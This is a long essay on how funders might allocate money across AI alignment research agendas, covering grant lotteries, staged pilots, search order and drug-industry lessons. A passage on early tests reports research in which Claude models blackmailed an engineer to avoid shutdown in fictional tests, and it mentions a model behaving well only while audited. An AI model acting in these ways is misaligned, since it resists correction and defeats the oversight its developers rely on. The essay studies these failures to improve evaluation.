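Kitcher pointed out that selfish motives can help spread researchers across agendas. Suppose there is a prize for success, and everyone on the successful agenda is equally likely to win it. With all ten researchers on the stronger agenda, each has a 4.5% chance of the prize. The first to move to the weaker agenda would have a 6% chance, so somebody will move. A second researcher also gains by moving, but a third does not. That leaves eight on the stronger agenda and two on the weaker one, with a 47.9% chance that at least one agenda succeeds, which is almost the best possible.

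Ambition is less effective at spreading researchers out if an agenda needs a critical mass. Kitcher also considered cases where the chance of success rises slowly as the first researchers join, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose there are 20 researchers and two agendas with the same maximum chances of 50% and 30%, and each agenda needs ten people to reach its maximum. If the agendas are independent, putting ten people on each would give a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% if all 20 join the stronger agenda. But a single person who left the stronger agenda would cut her chance of the prize from 2.5% to 0.8%, so nobody leaves alone. If five people moved together, each would have a 3% chance. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors can be useful here because their staff move with them. A funder can do something similar by funding a whole team at once.

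If that example had only ten researchers, all of them should join the stronger agenda. That gives a 50% chance, whereas a seven-three split gives 43%. So a field may need to concentrate while it is small and spread out as it grows.

One of Kitcher's historical examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the idea anyway. Kitcher thought science was better off for it, though he didn't claim that du Toit was more reasonable than his colleagues. A field can benefit from having a few people work on an idea that most of its members rightly consider unlikely.

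Credit may not spread alignment researchers across agendas as well as the prize does in Kitcher's model. Many people can publish useful papers on a popular method without anyone solving the problem behind it, so newcomers can still earn credit on a crowded agenda. The many papers on sparse autoencoders suggest that this happens.

### Where alignment researchers work, and what it takes to move them

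*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. Adding up its list of active organisations by main area gives this distribution.

| Main area of the organisation | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed or other research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Language model safety | 82 | 14% |
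| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Control of untrusted models | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Everything else | 41 | 7% |

These figures are rough. The analysis puts each organisation in one category, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic appear under interpretability. Its author guessed how many staff each organisation had from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter argued from past revisions that the true total could be 50% to 100% higher.

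Headcounts also depend heavily on how safety work is defined. The analysis counts 15 people at OpenAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that in 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 200 there, and about 373 across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the four companies' staff. Olson did not specify which jobs count as safety, so some of these people may work on policy or everyday misuse.

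Published papers suggest the mix has changed a lot. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%, and agent foundations fell from 18% to 1%. The 2020 shares probably come from very few papers, since the unrounded figures of 55.9% and 17.6% match 19 and 6 papers out of 34. The decline in agent foundations may also partly reflect where its researchers publish, since they often post their work on forums. Still, agent foundations is also about 1% of the field in the staff figures.

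If a funder thinks this mix is wrong, moving established researchers may be expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied NIH offers of money for work on particular topics and found that getting biomedical scientists to change direction even slightly takes a substantial amount. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), summarizing an earlier draft, reported that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference in practice, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

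Targeted funding may still be worthwhile despite high switching costs. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may outweigh the extra cost. In the draft, he had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal.

Alignment researchers may be able to switch topics more easily than biomedical scientists. Many are early in their careers, and someone who can train and test language models can use that skill on several agendas. An interpretability researcher could probably move fairly easily to monitoring a model's written reasoning, but might have to retrain from the beginning to prove theorems about ideal agents.

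A funder can also change how researchers are spread across agendas without moving anyone. The number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21% a year. If that continues for three years, at least 44% of the people in the field will be newcomers, and fellowships can influence which agendas they learn. But five researchers can't train fifty newcomers a year, so a funder who wants a small agenda to grow may first have to pay for a few experienced people to join it.

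## Drawing lots among proposals that pass review

A funder that spreads money across agendas will often have more good proposals than it can pay for, and some may still be tied after several independent reviews. Some science funders break such ties by drawing lots, and a few use a draw for every award. This is called partial randomisation because reviewers first screen the proposals for quality, and only those that pass enter the draw.

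The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research charity independent of the carmaker, drew lots in this way in 2017 for Experiment!, a scheme for bold ideas in science and engineering. Its staff shortlisted 119 of 594 applications. A jury of eight rejected 34 of those and chose 17 for direct funding. The 85 proposals that had passed the jury then went into a lottery drum. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), published by DORA, a group that campaigns to reform research assessment, explains that these included the jury's favourites. Staff and jury had removed 86% of the applications before the draw.

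### How much to leave to chance

In *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024) sorted existing schemes by how much they leave to chance. They found no funder that had awarded research grants purely by lot.

| Design | What reviewers decide | What the draw decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw among all that pass | Which proposals are good enough | Every award | British Academy, Health Research Council of New Zealand |
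| Draw plus direct awards | Which are good enough, and which are best | The remaining awards | Volkswagen Foundation, Austrian Science Fund |
| Draw near the funding line | Nearly every award | Ties for the last places | Swiss National Science Foundation, Research Council of Norway |

Feliciani and colleagues then simulated panels choosing among 100 proposals, and compared their choices with those each panel would have made with unlimited time and no bias. Drawing lots only to break ties gave almost the same results as ordinary review. When panels awarded some grants directly and drew lots for the rest, the results depended heavily on whether the draw decided 10% or 90% of the grants, but Feliciani and colleagues found nothing in the literature on how to set that share.

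The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical model to decide which proposals are close enough to draw between. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + quality of the proposal + leniency of the assessor + noise

The model corrects for harsh and generous assessors and estimates how likely each proposal is to be better than each of the others. From this it calculates an expected rank:

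expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the chance that each is better

If proposal B has a 30% chance of being better than A, and C has a 10% chance, A's expected rank is 1.4. The foundation sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. A proposal enters the lottery if the line falls within the range that has a 50% probability of containing its true rank.

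Heyard and colleagues tried this on a 2020 call for fellowships. The medicine panel could fund seven of the 14 proposals it discussed. The method recommended funding the top five, rejecting the bottom five and drawing lots among the other four for the last two places. Three of the five panels needed no draw. The 50% range was a "political choice" to keep the draws small, and a wider range would have left more to chance. The foundation introduced the method in 2022, according to the University of Zurich's Center for Reproducible Science.

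Any sharp boundary around a draw has a drawback. A proposal just below the boundary has no chance of funding, and one more point from one reviewer can lift it into the pool. In real review data, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that changing one review by one point could shift a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points. They suggest letting the chance rise steadily with the score:

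chance of funding = *w* × score + *b*, but never below 0 or above 1

Here *w* sets how much a proposal's score affects its chance of being funded, and the funder picks *b* so that the chances add up to the number of grants. With *w* = 2 and *b* = −0.6, a proposal scoring 0.4 has a 20% chance and one scoring 0.7 has an 80% chance.

Some funders also let a single reviewer select a proposal for funding. In the Danish Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous proposal, and each member may cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*, which describes research on the scheme, calls this vote a "golden ticket". One Volkswagen juror used a similar "wild card" in 2017 to overrule the rest of the jury.

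Averaging scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes, so a proposal that one expert thinks brilliant and two think hopeless may never reach the lottery pool. A golden ticket, which lets one reviewer approve a proposal without a draw, helps with this problem. Verifiable AI architectures, which sharply divided the experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, might do better under this rule. The danger is the unilateralist's curse, since the reviewer who uses the ticket may be the one who has overestimated the proposal most. Limiting each reviewer to one ticket reduces the damage.

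### Saving applicants' effort

The most developed argument for drawing lots is about the time researchers spend on proposals. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) models grant applications as a contest. Each researcher has an idea of a certain value and decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal takes more time away from research, though a better idea is easier to write up well. Researchers keep improving their proposals until the extra chance of funding is no longer worth the extra time.

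Suppose reviewers judge proposals perfectly and there is money for the best 15%. Each winner must then write a proposal so strong that matching it would take the best of the losers effort worth as much as the grant. When awards are scarce, that loser's idea is almost as good as the winners', so the winners give up nearly as much research to write their proposals as the grants make possible. In the extreme case of one award among very many applicants, science gains nothing.

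A draw makes passing review less valuable. If 45% of applicants pass and a third of those are funded, passing is worth only a third of a grant, so applicants put in less effort. The bar for passing is also lower than it would be if review alone decided who was funded. The table below uses Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative assumptions, in which ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1, and assumes perfect reviewers.

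| | Contest for the top 15% | Draw among the top 45%, a third of whom win |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a funded project | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Research lost to writing proposals, per award | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net gain per award | 0.18 | 0.28 |

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the draw funds worse projects on average but yields more research overall. They did not base the model's assumptions on data, so the size of the gain means little. The mechanism has some anecdotal support. In 2014 an Australian medical funder halved the length of its application form, and researchers spent more time on their applications. This is what the model predicts, since the prize and the competition were the same.

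A lottery may not save applicants time. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020), most of the surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their application. A draw may also attract more applicants. At the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, applications for small research grants rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round after it introduced a draw. With that increase, the total time spent applying would fall only if each application took less than about 55% as long as before.

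*New arguments for a pure lottery in research funding* argues that a partial lottery cannot reduce the enormous amount of time wasted, because researchers still have to compete for reviewers' approval. One alternative is to hold the draw first and review only the winners' proposals. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports that a German funding programme that did this had lower estimated costs, but a funder using this method would lose some excellent proposals before anyone had reviewed them.

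### Reducing bias and exploring more widely

A draw gives every proposal in the pool the same chance, whoever wrote it, but reviewers can still be biased when they decide who enters. The British Academy draws lots among the roughly 60% of applicants who pass its quality threshold. In the first three years, people of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders, according to *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). If their success relative to other applicants had stayed the same, the change in applications alone would have raised their share of awards to about 16%, which suggests that much of the increase came from who applied.

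Other causes could have changed the mix of applicants too. To check, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation … change the characteristics of applicants?*, compared the small grants with two of the academy's fellowships. They found that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. At the Volkswagen Foundation, the mix of applicants stayed much the same, but more of the grants went to early-career researchers, women and smaller subjects.

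Alignment funders may worry more about bias towards familiar ideas. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* simulates research as a landscape in which each location is a possible project and its height is the importance of what the project would discover. Reviewers in the simulation can judge only projects close to work that somebody has already done, so they keep funding familiar areas. Random choice sometimes funds projects in unexplored areas. The effect depended on the landscape's size, and on large landscapes funding that included random choice was significantly better than peer review at finding important truths.

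Nobody knows how large the landscape of alignment ideas is, and Avin calls the models in this literature "fairly abstract (by necessity)" in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018). A partial draw explores less than the random choice modelled in the simulation, because reviewers may reject the strangest proposals at the threshold. If nine of the ten proposals in the pool are about interpretability, the draw will mostly fund interpretability. A funder that wants exploration has to set a low threshold or attract unusual proposals.

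### Whether lotteries select better research

The best-known experiment comes from the Health Research Council of New Zealand, which began funding small exploratory projects by lottery in 2013. The council chose recipients at random from a shortlist drawn up by reviewers. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compares winners with losers among 88 of these researchers, who were followed for an average of 3.8 years.

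| Outcome | Winners' rate divided by losers' rate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

The winners published 5% fewer papers than the losers, but the data are consistent with anything from 33% fewer to 39% more. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, called the results inconclusive in an announcement by HERC, a health economics research centre at Oxford. A similar study would need about 700 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in publications.

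The trial assigned money at random and compared people who received it with people who didn't, so even a precise result would show the effect of the money, not whether a lottery chooses better research than a panel does. The British Academy can't answer that question yet either. It extended its trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to study the results of grants that last up to two years.

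The Volkswagen Foundation compared jury-selected and lottery-selected projects more directly. According to DORA, the two groups produced very similar publications, patents and career effects. That suggests the jury gained little by ranking proposals after removing the weak ones. But the foundation's Experiment! program made only 183 grants over eight calls, half of them before the draw began, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

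After running its own simulations and trials, the UK government's Metascience Unit concluded in *A year in metascience (2025)* that the evidence is insufficient to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool. The unit had clearer success with adding reviewers. In a trial where applicants reviewed each other's proposals, the reliability of scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. For a funder whose reviewers disagree, adding reviewers may therefore help more than a draw, if it can find them.

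### What a draw can teach a funder

The arguments about effort, bias and exploration get most of the attention, but a draw also lets a funder find out how good its reviewers are. Normally a funder sees results only for the proposals its reviewers liked best. If those projects do well, it can't tell whether the ones it rejected would have done just as well. A draw funds proposals from across the pool, including some the reviewers would have turned down, so the funder can compare their results with those of the reviewers' favorites.

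Suppose 40 alignment proposals pass review, and reviewers give each a probability of producing a result that another group replicates within two years. The funder draws 20 at random to fund. Two years later, it can calculate the reviewers' Brier score and AUC from those 20 projects, without the bias of having funded only the reviewers' favourites. If it also follows the 20 proposals that weren't drawn, it can estimate how much difference its money made.

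Scoring reviewers' predictions takes far fewer projects than measuring the effect of funding. If half the projects succeed, about 65 funded projects would give an 80% chance of distinguishing reviewers with an AUC of 0.7 from reviewers who are guessing. Measuring gains of the size forecast for the 18 AI safety proposals in the summer of 2026 would take about 360 proposals, half of them unfunded.

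The idea goes back at least to 1998, when Daniel Greenberg proposed drawing lots and evaluating the science afterwards (Stafford, 2025, *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*). The Volkswagen Foundation kept its jury's favourites in the lottery for a similar reason, to create two groups it could compare.

A funder can learn from a lottery and still use its reviewers' opinions by giving proposals with higher scores a higher chance of funding, as Goldberg and colleagues suggest. The funder knows each proposal's chance, so it can correct for it when estimating results. A funded project that had a 20% chance counts five times, because it represents about five similar proposals, four of which were not funded. The estimates are less precise than those from an equal draw, but the funder backs better proposals while it learns.

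Neither method shows whether reviewers were right to reject proposals below the threshold. To learn that, a funder would also have to fund a few of them. The funder also needs outcomes it can check, and it can't check whether a project reduced the risk of catastrophe.

### Where a draw would suit alignment research

A draw makes most sense for small grants. Most early schemes funded short projects, and Experiment! gave at most €120,000 for 18 months, according to *The experimental research funder's handbook*. An alignment funder could draw lots for exploratory grants or fellowship places. A draw makes less sense for a programme costing tens of millions of dollars, where the funder can afford to investigate each proposal closely. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* warns that funding gaps may disproportionately harm large research groups, and an interpretability team that lost a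 draw might have to dismiss people it had spent years training.

A draw also requires more good proposals than the funder can afford. If 12 proposals pass review and there is money for 15, the funder should fund them all. Small draws also provide little evidence about how well reviewers judge proposals. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes a University of Leeds trial of partial randomisation on an internal fund, in which six of 26 eligible applications entered the draw and one won. Alignment funders could combine results from several rounds, or run draws together, to reach the 65 or so projects needed to judge their reviewers.

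Losers may find money elsewhere, which would reduce the measured effect of a grant. If 40% of them did, the difference between winners and losers would shrink by about 40%. This smaller difference is more useful than the full effect of the money to a funder interested in counterfactual value, but it leaves out what the other donors would have funded if they hadn't funded the losers.

Harmful projects are a more serious problem in alignment than in the humanities. A safety project might speed up the development of dangerous systems, or publish a method that helps models evade monitoring. If nine proposals in a pool are each worth 1 and the tenth is worth −20, a random choice is worth −1.1 on average, and the funder would do better to fund nothing. Reviewers should check for harm separately before the draw, and nobody should be able to use a golden ticket to override a serious objection.

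How much a draw wastes depends on the reviewers' skill and on how much the proposals in the pool differ. Suppose 20 proposals pass and the funder can afford five. If true values and scores follow bell curves, the five with the highest scores would be better than five drawn at random by these amounts:

| Correlation between scores and true value | If the standard deviation of value is half the average | If it is twice the average |
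|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 146% |

If the correlation is 0.1 and the proposals are fairly similar in value, the top scorers are only 6% better than five chosen at random, so the effort saved and what funders would learn about the reviewers could easily justify a draw. A draw would be hard to justify if the correlation were 0.3 and the proposals differed greatly in value. People who believe that a few alignment projects are worth far more than the rest should therefore be wary of lotteries, even if they think reviewers have little skill.

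In Anthropic's TASTE test, safety researchers agreed much more often when one of them had a strong, confident preference. A funder could therefore make direct awards to proposals that several reviewers confidently favor and draw lots among the rest, where choosing by score helps least.

Feliciani and colleagues' list of 11 funders that use lotteries includes no alignment funder. The list covers only schemes with clear public rules and ends in 2024, so it could have missed a small or recent trial. Coefficient Giving has at least co-funded research on how to fund science, through a £5 million programme with the UK Metascience Unit that supported 23 international projects.

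## Funding in stages and deciding when to stop

Small exploratory grants suit a lottery partly because little money is at stake in each one. They also let a funder see the result of a first piece of work before deciding whether to spend a large sum. The first grant is therefore worth more than the research it directly produces, because it also gives the funder the option to continue.

### What a pilot is worth

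If an agenda would cost $10 million to pursue fully and success would be worth $40 million to the funder, the funder breaks even at a 25% chance of success. If the funder puts the chance at 20%, funding the agenda outright loses $2 million on average (0.20 × 40 − 10), so it should refuse.

Now offer the funder a $500,000 pilot that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the agenda would work. Of 100 such agendas, 16 would pass the pilot and work, and another 16 would pass and not work. A pass raises the chance of success from 20% to 50%, and at those odds the full grant is worth $10 million on average. Since 32% of agendas pass:

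value of offering the pilot = 0.32 × $10 million − $0.5 million = $2.7 million

The pilot is valuable because it lets the funder drop the other 68 agendas before spending $10 million on each. This is true even if the pilot produces no useful research. The table shows how this value depends on the funder's starting estimate.

| Chance the agenda works | Average value without the pilot | Average value with the pilot | What the funder does after the pilot |
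|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 (refuse) | −$0.5 million | Refuses anyway, since a pass raises the chance only to 17% |
| 20% | 0 (refuse) | $2.7 million | Funds the agenda if it passes |
| 40% | $6.0 million | $7.9 million | Drops the agenda if it fails |
| 60% | $14.0 million | $13.5 million | Funds it anyway, since a failure still leaves a 27% chance |

A pilot is worth funding only if some result would change the decision. With these numbers, that means a starting estimate between about 10% and 54%. A funder optimistic enough to go ahead whatever the pilot showed should skip it and start the full project.

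The pilot's accuracy matters as much as the starting estimate. For the agenda with a 20% chance, a pilot that is right 80% of the time is worth $3.2 million before subtracting its cost, while one that is right 60% of the time is worth $0.4 million, which is less than it costs. If the pilot is right less than 57% of the time, no result could justify the full grant.

### Which agenda to test first

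A funder with several candidates also has to choose the order in which to fund them. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem. Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and odds of holding prizes of various sizes. She opens them one at a time, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

Weitzman gave each box a reservation price, *z*. This is the size of a guaranteed prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box first. If she learns the contents immediately, *z* is the number that satisfies:

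cost of opening = average of (prize − *z*), counting prizes below *z* as zero

She should open the box with the highest *z* next, and stop when the best prize so far is above the *z* of every box still closed. If a box holds either a prize *R*, with probability *p*, or nothing, and costs *c* to open, the formula becomes:

*z* = *R* − *c*/*p*

Weitzman's own example is a company looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha technology costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal odds. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. The company should develop omega first, even though at 10% interest per period alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7, because omega's reservation price, allowing for the delays, is 58.0 and alpha's is 55.8. If omega works, the company never has to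 pay for alpha, whereas if it starts with alpha and saves only 55, it will want to try omega anyway.

The order makes little difference here, since starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9. Prizes below *z* don't affect a box's place in the order, because Pandora can always keep something better, so a wider spread of outcomes moves a box up the list. A low average payoff is therefore a poor reason to test a long shot last. When every agenda would solve the same problem equally well, the rule simplifies to testing first whichever has the highest chance of success per dollar. For example, a $500,000 test with a 10% chance of success goes before a $3 million test with a 30% chance.

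Weitzman called many of his assumptions unrealistic, and several are far from true of alignment research. He assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, but if one agenda fails because models' goals leave no readable traces, every other agenda that relies on such traces looks worse. He also left out deadlines, testing several options at once, and abandoning a project halfway. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, relaxed another assumption by letting the searcher take a box without opening it, as a funder does when it skips the pilot. This can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop.

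### Testing rivals at the same time

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson asked when an air force should build several rival aircraft prototypes at once. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes his example. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of showing in tests that its design is good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while any other design needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds one or more prototypes, then finishes a good design if it has one.

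Scherer added an alternative Nelson had left out, which is to build one prototype and start another only if the first turns out badly. The last column below adds $1 million for each month, the cost Nelson assigned to delay.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 | $138.8 million |
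| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes in parallel is cheaper and faster than building one, because having a second often lets the air force avoid finishing a bad design. Building as many as three, one after another, is the cheapest plan but also the slowest. It is better than the parallel plans only if a month of delay costs less than about $510,000.

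In an earlier RAND memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found that parallel work is most clearly justified when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. The first two conditions clearly hold for alignment. The third holds for agendas that researchers can test on small models, but much less well for agendas such as Safeguarded AI, where the difficult question is whether the whole scheme works.

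The atomic bomb project met the first two conditions and went ahead without the third. American officials initially backed five methods of making fissile material and took four into production. In May 1942, each method was expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the government cancelled the centrifuge plant eleven months later. A funder who backed only the leading method in 1941 could easily have chosen centrifuges.

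A funder can also mix the two approaches by testing a few agendas at once and then a few more if none works. Scherer found that these mixed plans did best, but that going beyond two rounds added little. An alignment funder may therefore get most of the benefit of staged grants from a single well-chosen decision point between a small round and a large one.

### Whether the early result predicts the later one

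The value of funding in stages depends on predictive validity, which is how strongly an early test result correlates with the later outcome that matters. In the pilot example, a test that is right 80% of the time has a correlation of 0.51 with success. At 70% accuracy, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the pilot's value, before subtracting its cost, from $3.2 million to $1.8 million.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used this idea to explain why the cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratories became much faster at making and testing compounds. They modelled each candidate drug's score on an early test and its true clinical value as bell curves, and calculated how often a candidate that passed the test would succeed. When good candidates were rare, raising the correlation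 between test score and clinical value by 0.1 often helped more than testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing a hundred times as many.

Antibiotics fit this account. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, compares tests of a few hundred compounds in living animals in the 1930s with tests of about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets around 2000. The older tests were more productive. Scannell and Bosley also suggested that weak tests stay in use for decades because they find few good drugs, so the search for treatments continues. Once a good test has found good drugs for a disease, there is less reason to keep looking. This is a hypothesis, and other things changed over the same sixty years, including what regulators demanded.

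Their result applies less strongly to a funder with a short list. If a company chooses the best-scoring of 10,000 compounds, raising the correlation between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the average true value of its choice by 20%, while testing 100,000 compounds instead improves it by about 14%. But a funder choosing from 20 proposals with a correlation of 0.3 gains more from seeing 200 proposals than from raising the correlation to 0.4. The correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to match the longer list. However, finding another 180 serious proposals in a field of this size may be harder than improving the test.

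Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In Scannell and Bosley's model, where only the top tenth of candidates count as successes, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one success for every 14 candidates screened. With two tests in a row at correlations of 0.7, finding one success takes 33 candidates, and with three at 0.6 it takes 70. A second test can make the choice worse if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the outcome. A funder that made a team pass three similar safety benchmarks could run into this problem.

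Predictive validity is also hard to measure. Companies never learn how the compounds they rejected would have done in patients, and reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 takes hundreds of cases. Scannell and colleagues argue that even rough evidence is worth collecting, both on laboratory tests and on the committees that decide which projects continue. A committee that asks for the wrong information can have much lower predictive validity than the available evidence would allow.

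### Early tests in alignment

Alignment researchers can make a test less predictive by training on it. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being switched off. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to fix this. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting very similar temptations, which cut its rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included good reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

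A funder that had set a target of 1% would have called this a success. But training on cases so similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

In a second method, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, so the model itself was never the one tempted. This method did about as well on the original test with one twenty-eighth as much data, and it had the lowest overall misbehaviour on the audits. The original test scores didn't show that it had fixed much more than the first method. So a funder should judge a team at least partly on tests the team has not seen, and should be most suspicious of progress on a benchmark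 that resembles the training data.

A further problem is that a fix that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The evidence so far is encouraging, but covers only a modest range of model sizes. Chen and colleagues applied the fixes Claude had found for ten alignment failures to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements held. Scores on open-ended audits also rose with scores on the training benchmarks, which is direct evidence of predictive validity. However, optimising for only one benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised.

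The original models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones had no more than about 33 billion, fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020. Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a much stronger system, having Claude Sonnet 5 design training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the trained model came close to the released model's alignment scores on the same ten failures. This shows that the search can work on a frontier model, but not that a fix found on a 2-billion-parameter model will carry over to one, which a funder needs to know before relying on cheap pilots. They also measured only those ten failures, so their results don't show whether this kind of training would fix failures that are harder to measure, such as a model recognising an audit and behaving well until it ends.

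### Why failing projects continue

A pilot is useful only if the funder stops when the result is bad. Drug companies have found this difficult, even though their projects have clear phases and large sums are at stake. In 2015 Richard Peck and colleagues published an article on why companies struggle to end failing projects. The Medicine Maker's *Accepting R&D Failure*, which introduces an interview with one of the group, notes that companies sometimes apply to start human trials despite unpromising data.

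Incentives partly explain why drug projects are slow to be stopped. BioSpace's *Getting “Good Kills”* quotes Hal Barron, then head of research at the drug company GSK: "If you reward progression, you will get progression." The biotechnology news site Xconomy also blamed the way companies are organised. Big companies spread their staff thinly over many projects, so each one takes longer to reach a clear answer, and hiring outside firms to run trials distances managers from the results. Start-ups can work faster, but ending the project often means closing the company.

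Many companies working on Alzheimer's pursued the theory that a protein called amyloid causes the disease, and several developed drugs to block BACE, an enzyme that helps make amyloid. According to *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, a third BACE drug entered Phase III after the first two had shown no benefit, and a fourth followed after the third had failed. The article attributes this to organisational pressure, but its evidence is mainly the sequence of decisions. A company might have believed that its own drug was better or that earlier trials had treated patients too late. The FDA has since approved two drugs that remove amyloid by other means, after trials in which treated patients declined somewhat more slowly, though doctors still argue about whether the benefit is large enough to matter. A strict rule against funding amyloid research after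 2016 would have saved a great deal of money but might also have stopped those two drugs.

*Inefficiencies and Patient Burdens in the Development of the Targeted Cancer Drug* found a similar pattern with sorafenib. Researchers were good at confirming which cancers the drug helped with, but kept testing it without success in lung cancer, breast cancer and glioma, a brain tumour. The review suggests that one reason may be demand from doctors who had few other treatments to offer. Alignment funders could easily feel the same pressure, since their problem also looks urgent and has few promising solutions.

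### What happened when stopping became easier

AstraZeneca made the best-known attempt to change these habits. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010 and set out five criteria for continuing a project: the right target, patient, tissue, safety and commercial potential. The company also tried to build a culture that valued finding the truth over advancing projects. Mene Pangalos, its head of research, told Bloomberg that he had shut down about half the projects in the pipeline after he joined (*Big Pharma Grants License to Kill Drug Programs as Costs Surge*).

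The share of AstraZeneca's drug candidates that got from selection to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Closing projects can't explain most of that rise, because closing half the pipeline without losing a single future success would only have doubled the rate among the remaining projects, to 8%. *Six decades of evidence* points out that AstraZeneca also changed how it chose targets, set doses, selected patients and assessed safety, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

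AstraZeneca's figures should be read cautiously for other reasons too. The company started from below the industry average, so some improvement was likely anyway. Few drugs can complete all three phases in five years, so the 19% must mostly combine the progress of different drugs at different stages, as Citeline's industry-wide figures do. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) noted that the data covered well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, and suggested that new biology would be a better test. New biology is also the closer comparison for alignment research.

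Evidence from other companies points the same way but is no stronger. Disruptor League's *The Terminator Effect* (2014) describes an analysis of 842 molecules, of which 205 won approval. Of 18 attributes, a high rate of ending projects before Phase II was the most strongly associated with success. Companies that end more projects early will tend to have a higher success rate among the survivors even if they produce no more drugs in total. *Torching the Haystack* (2013) presents a mathematical model in which stopping weak drugs quickly reduces cost and time to market. In practice, the gain depends on how many good drugs the company drops by mistake. The 80% accurate pilot described earlier would reject a fifth of the agendas that would have worked.

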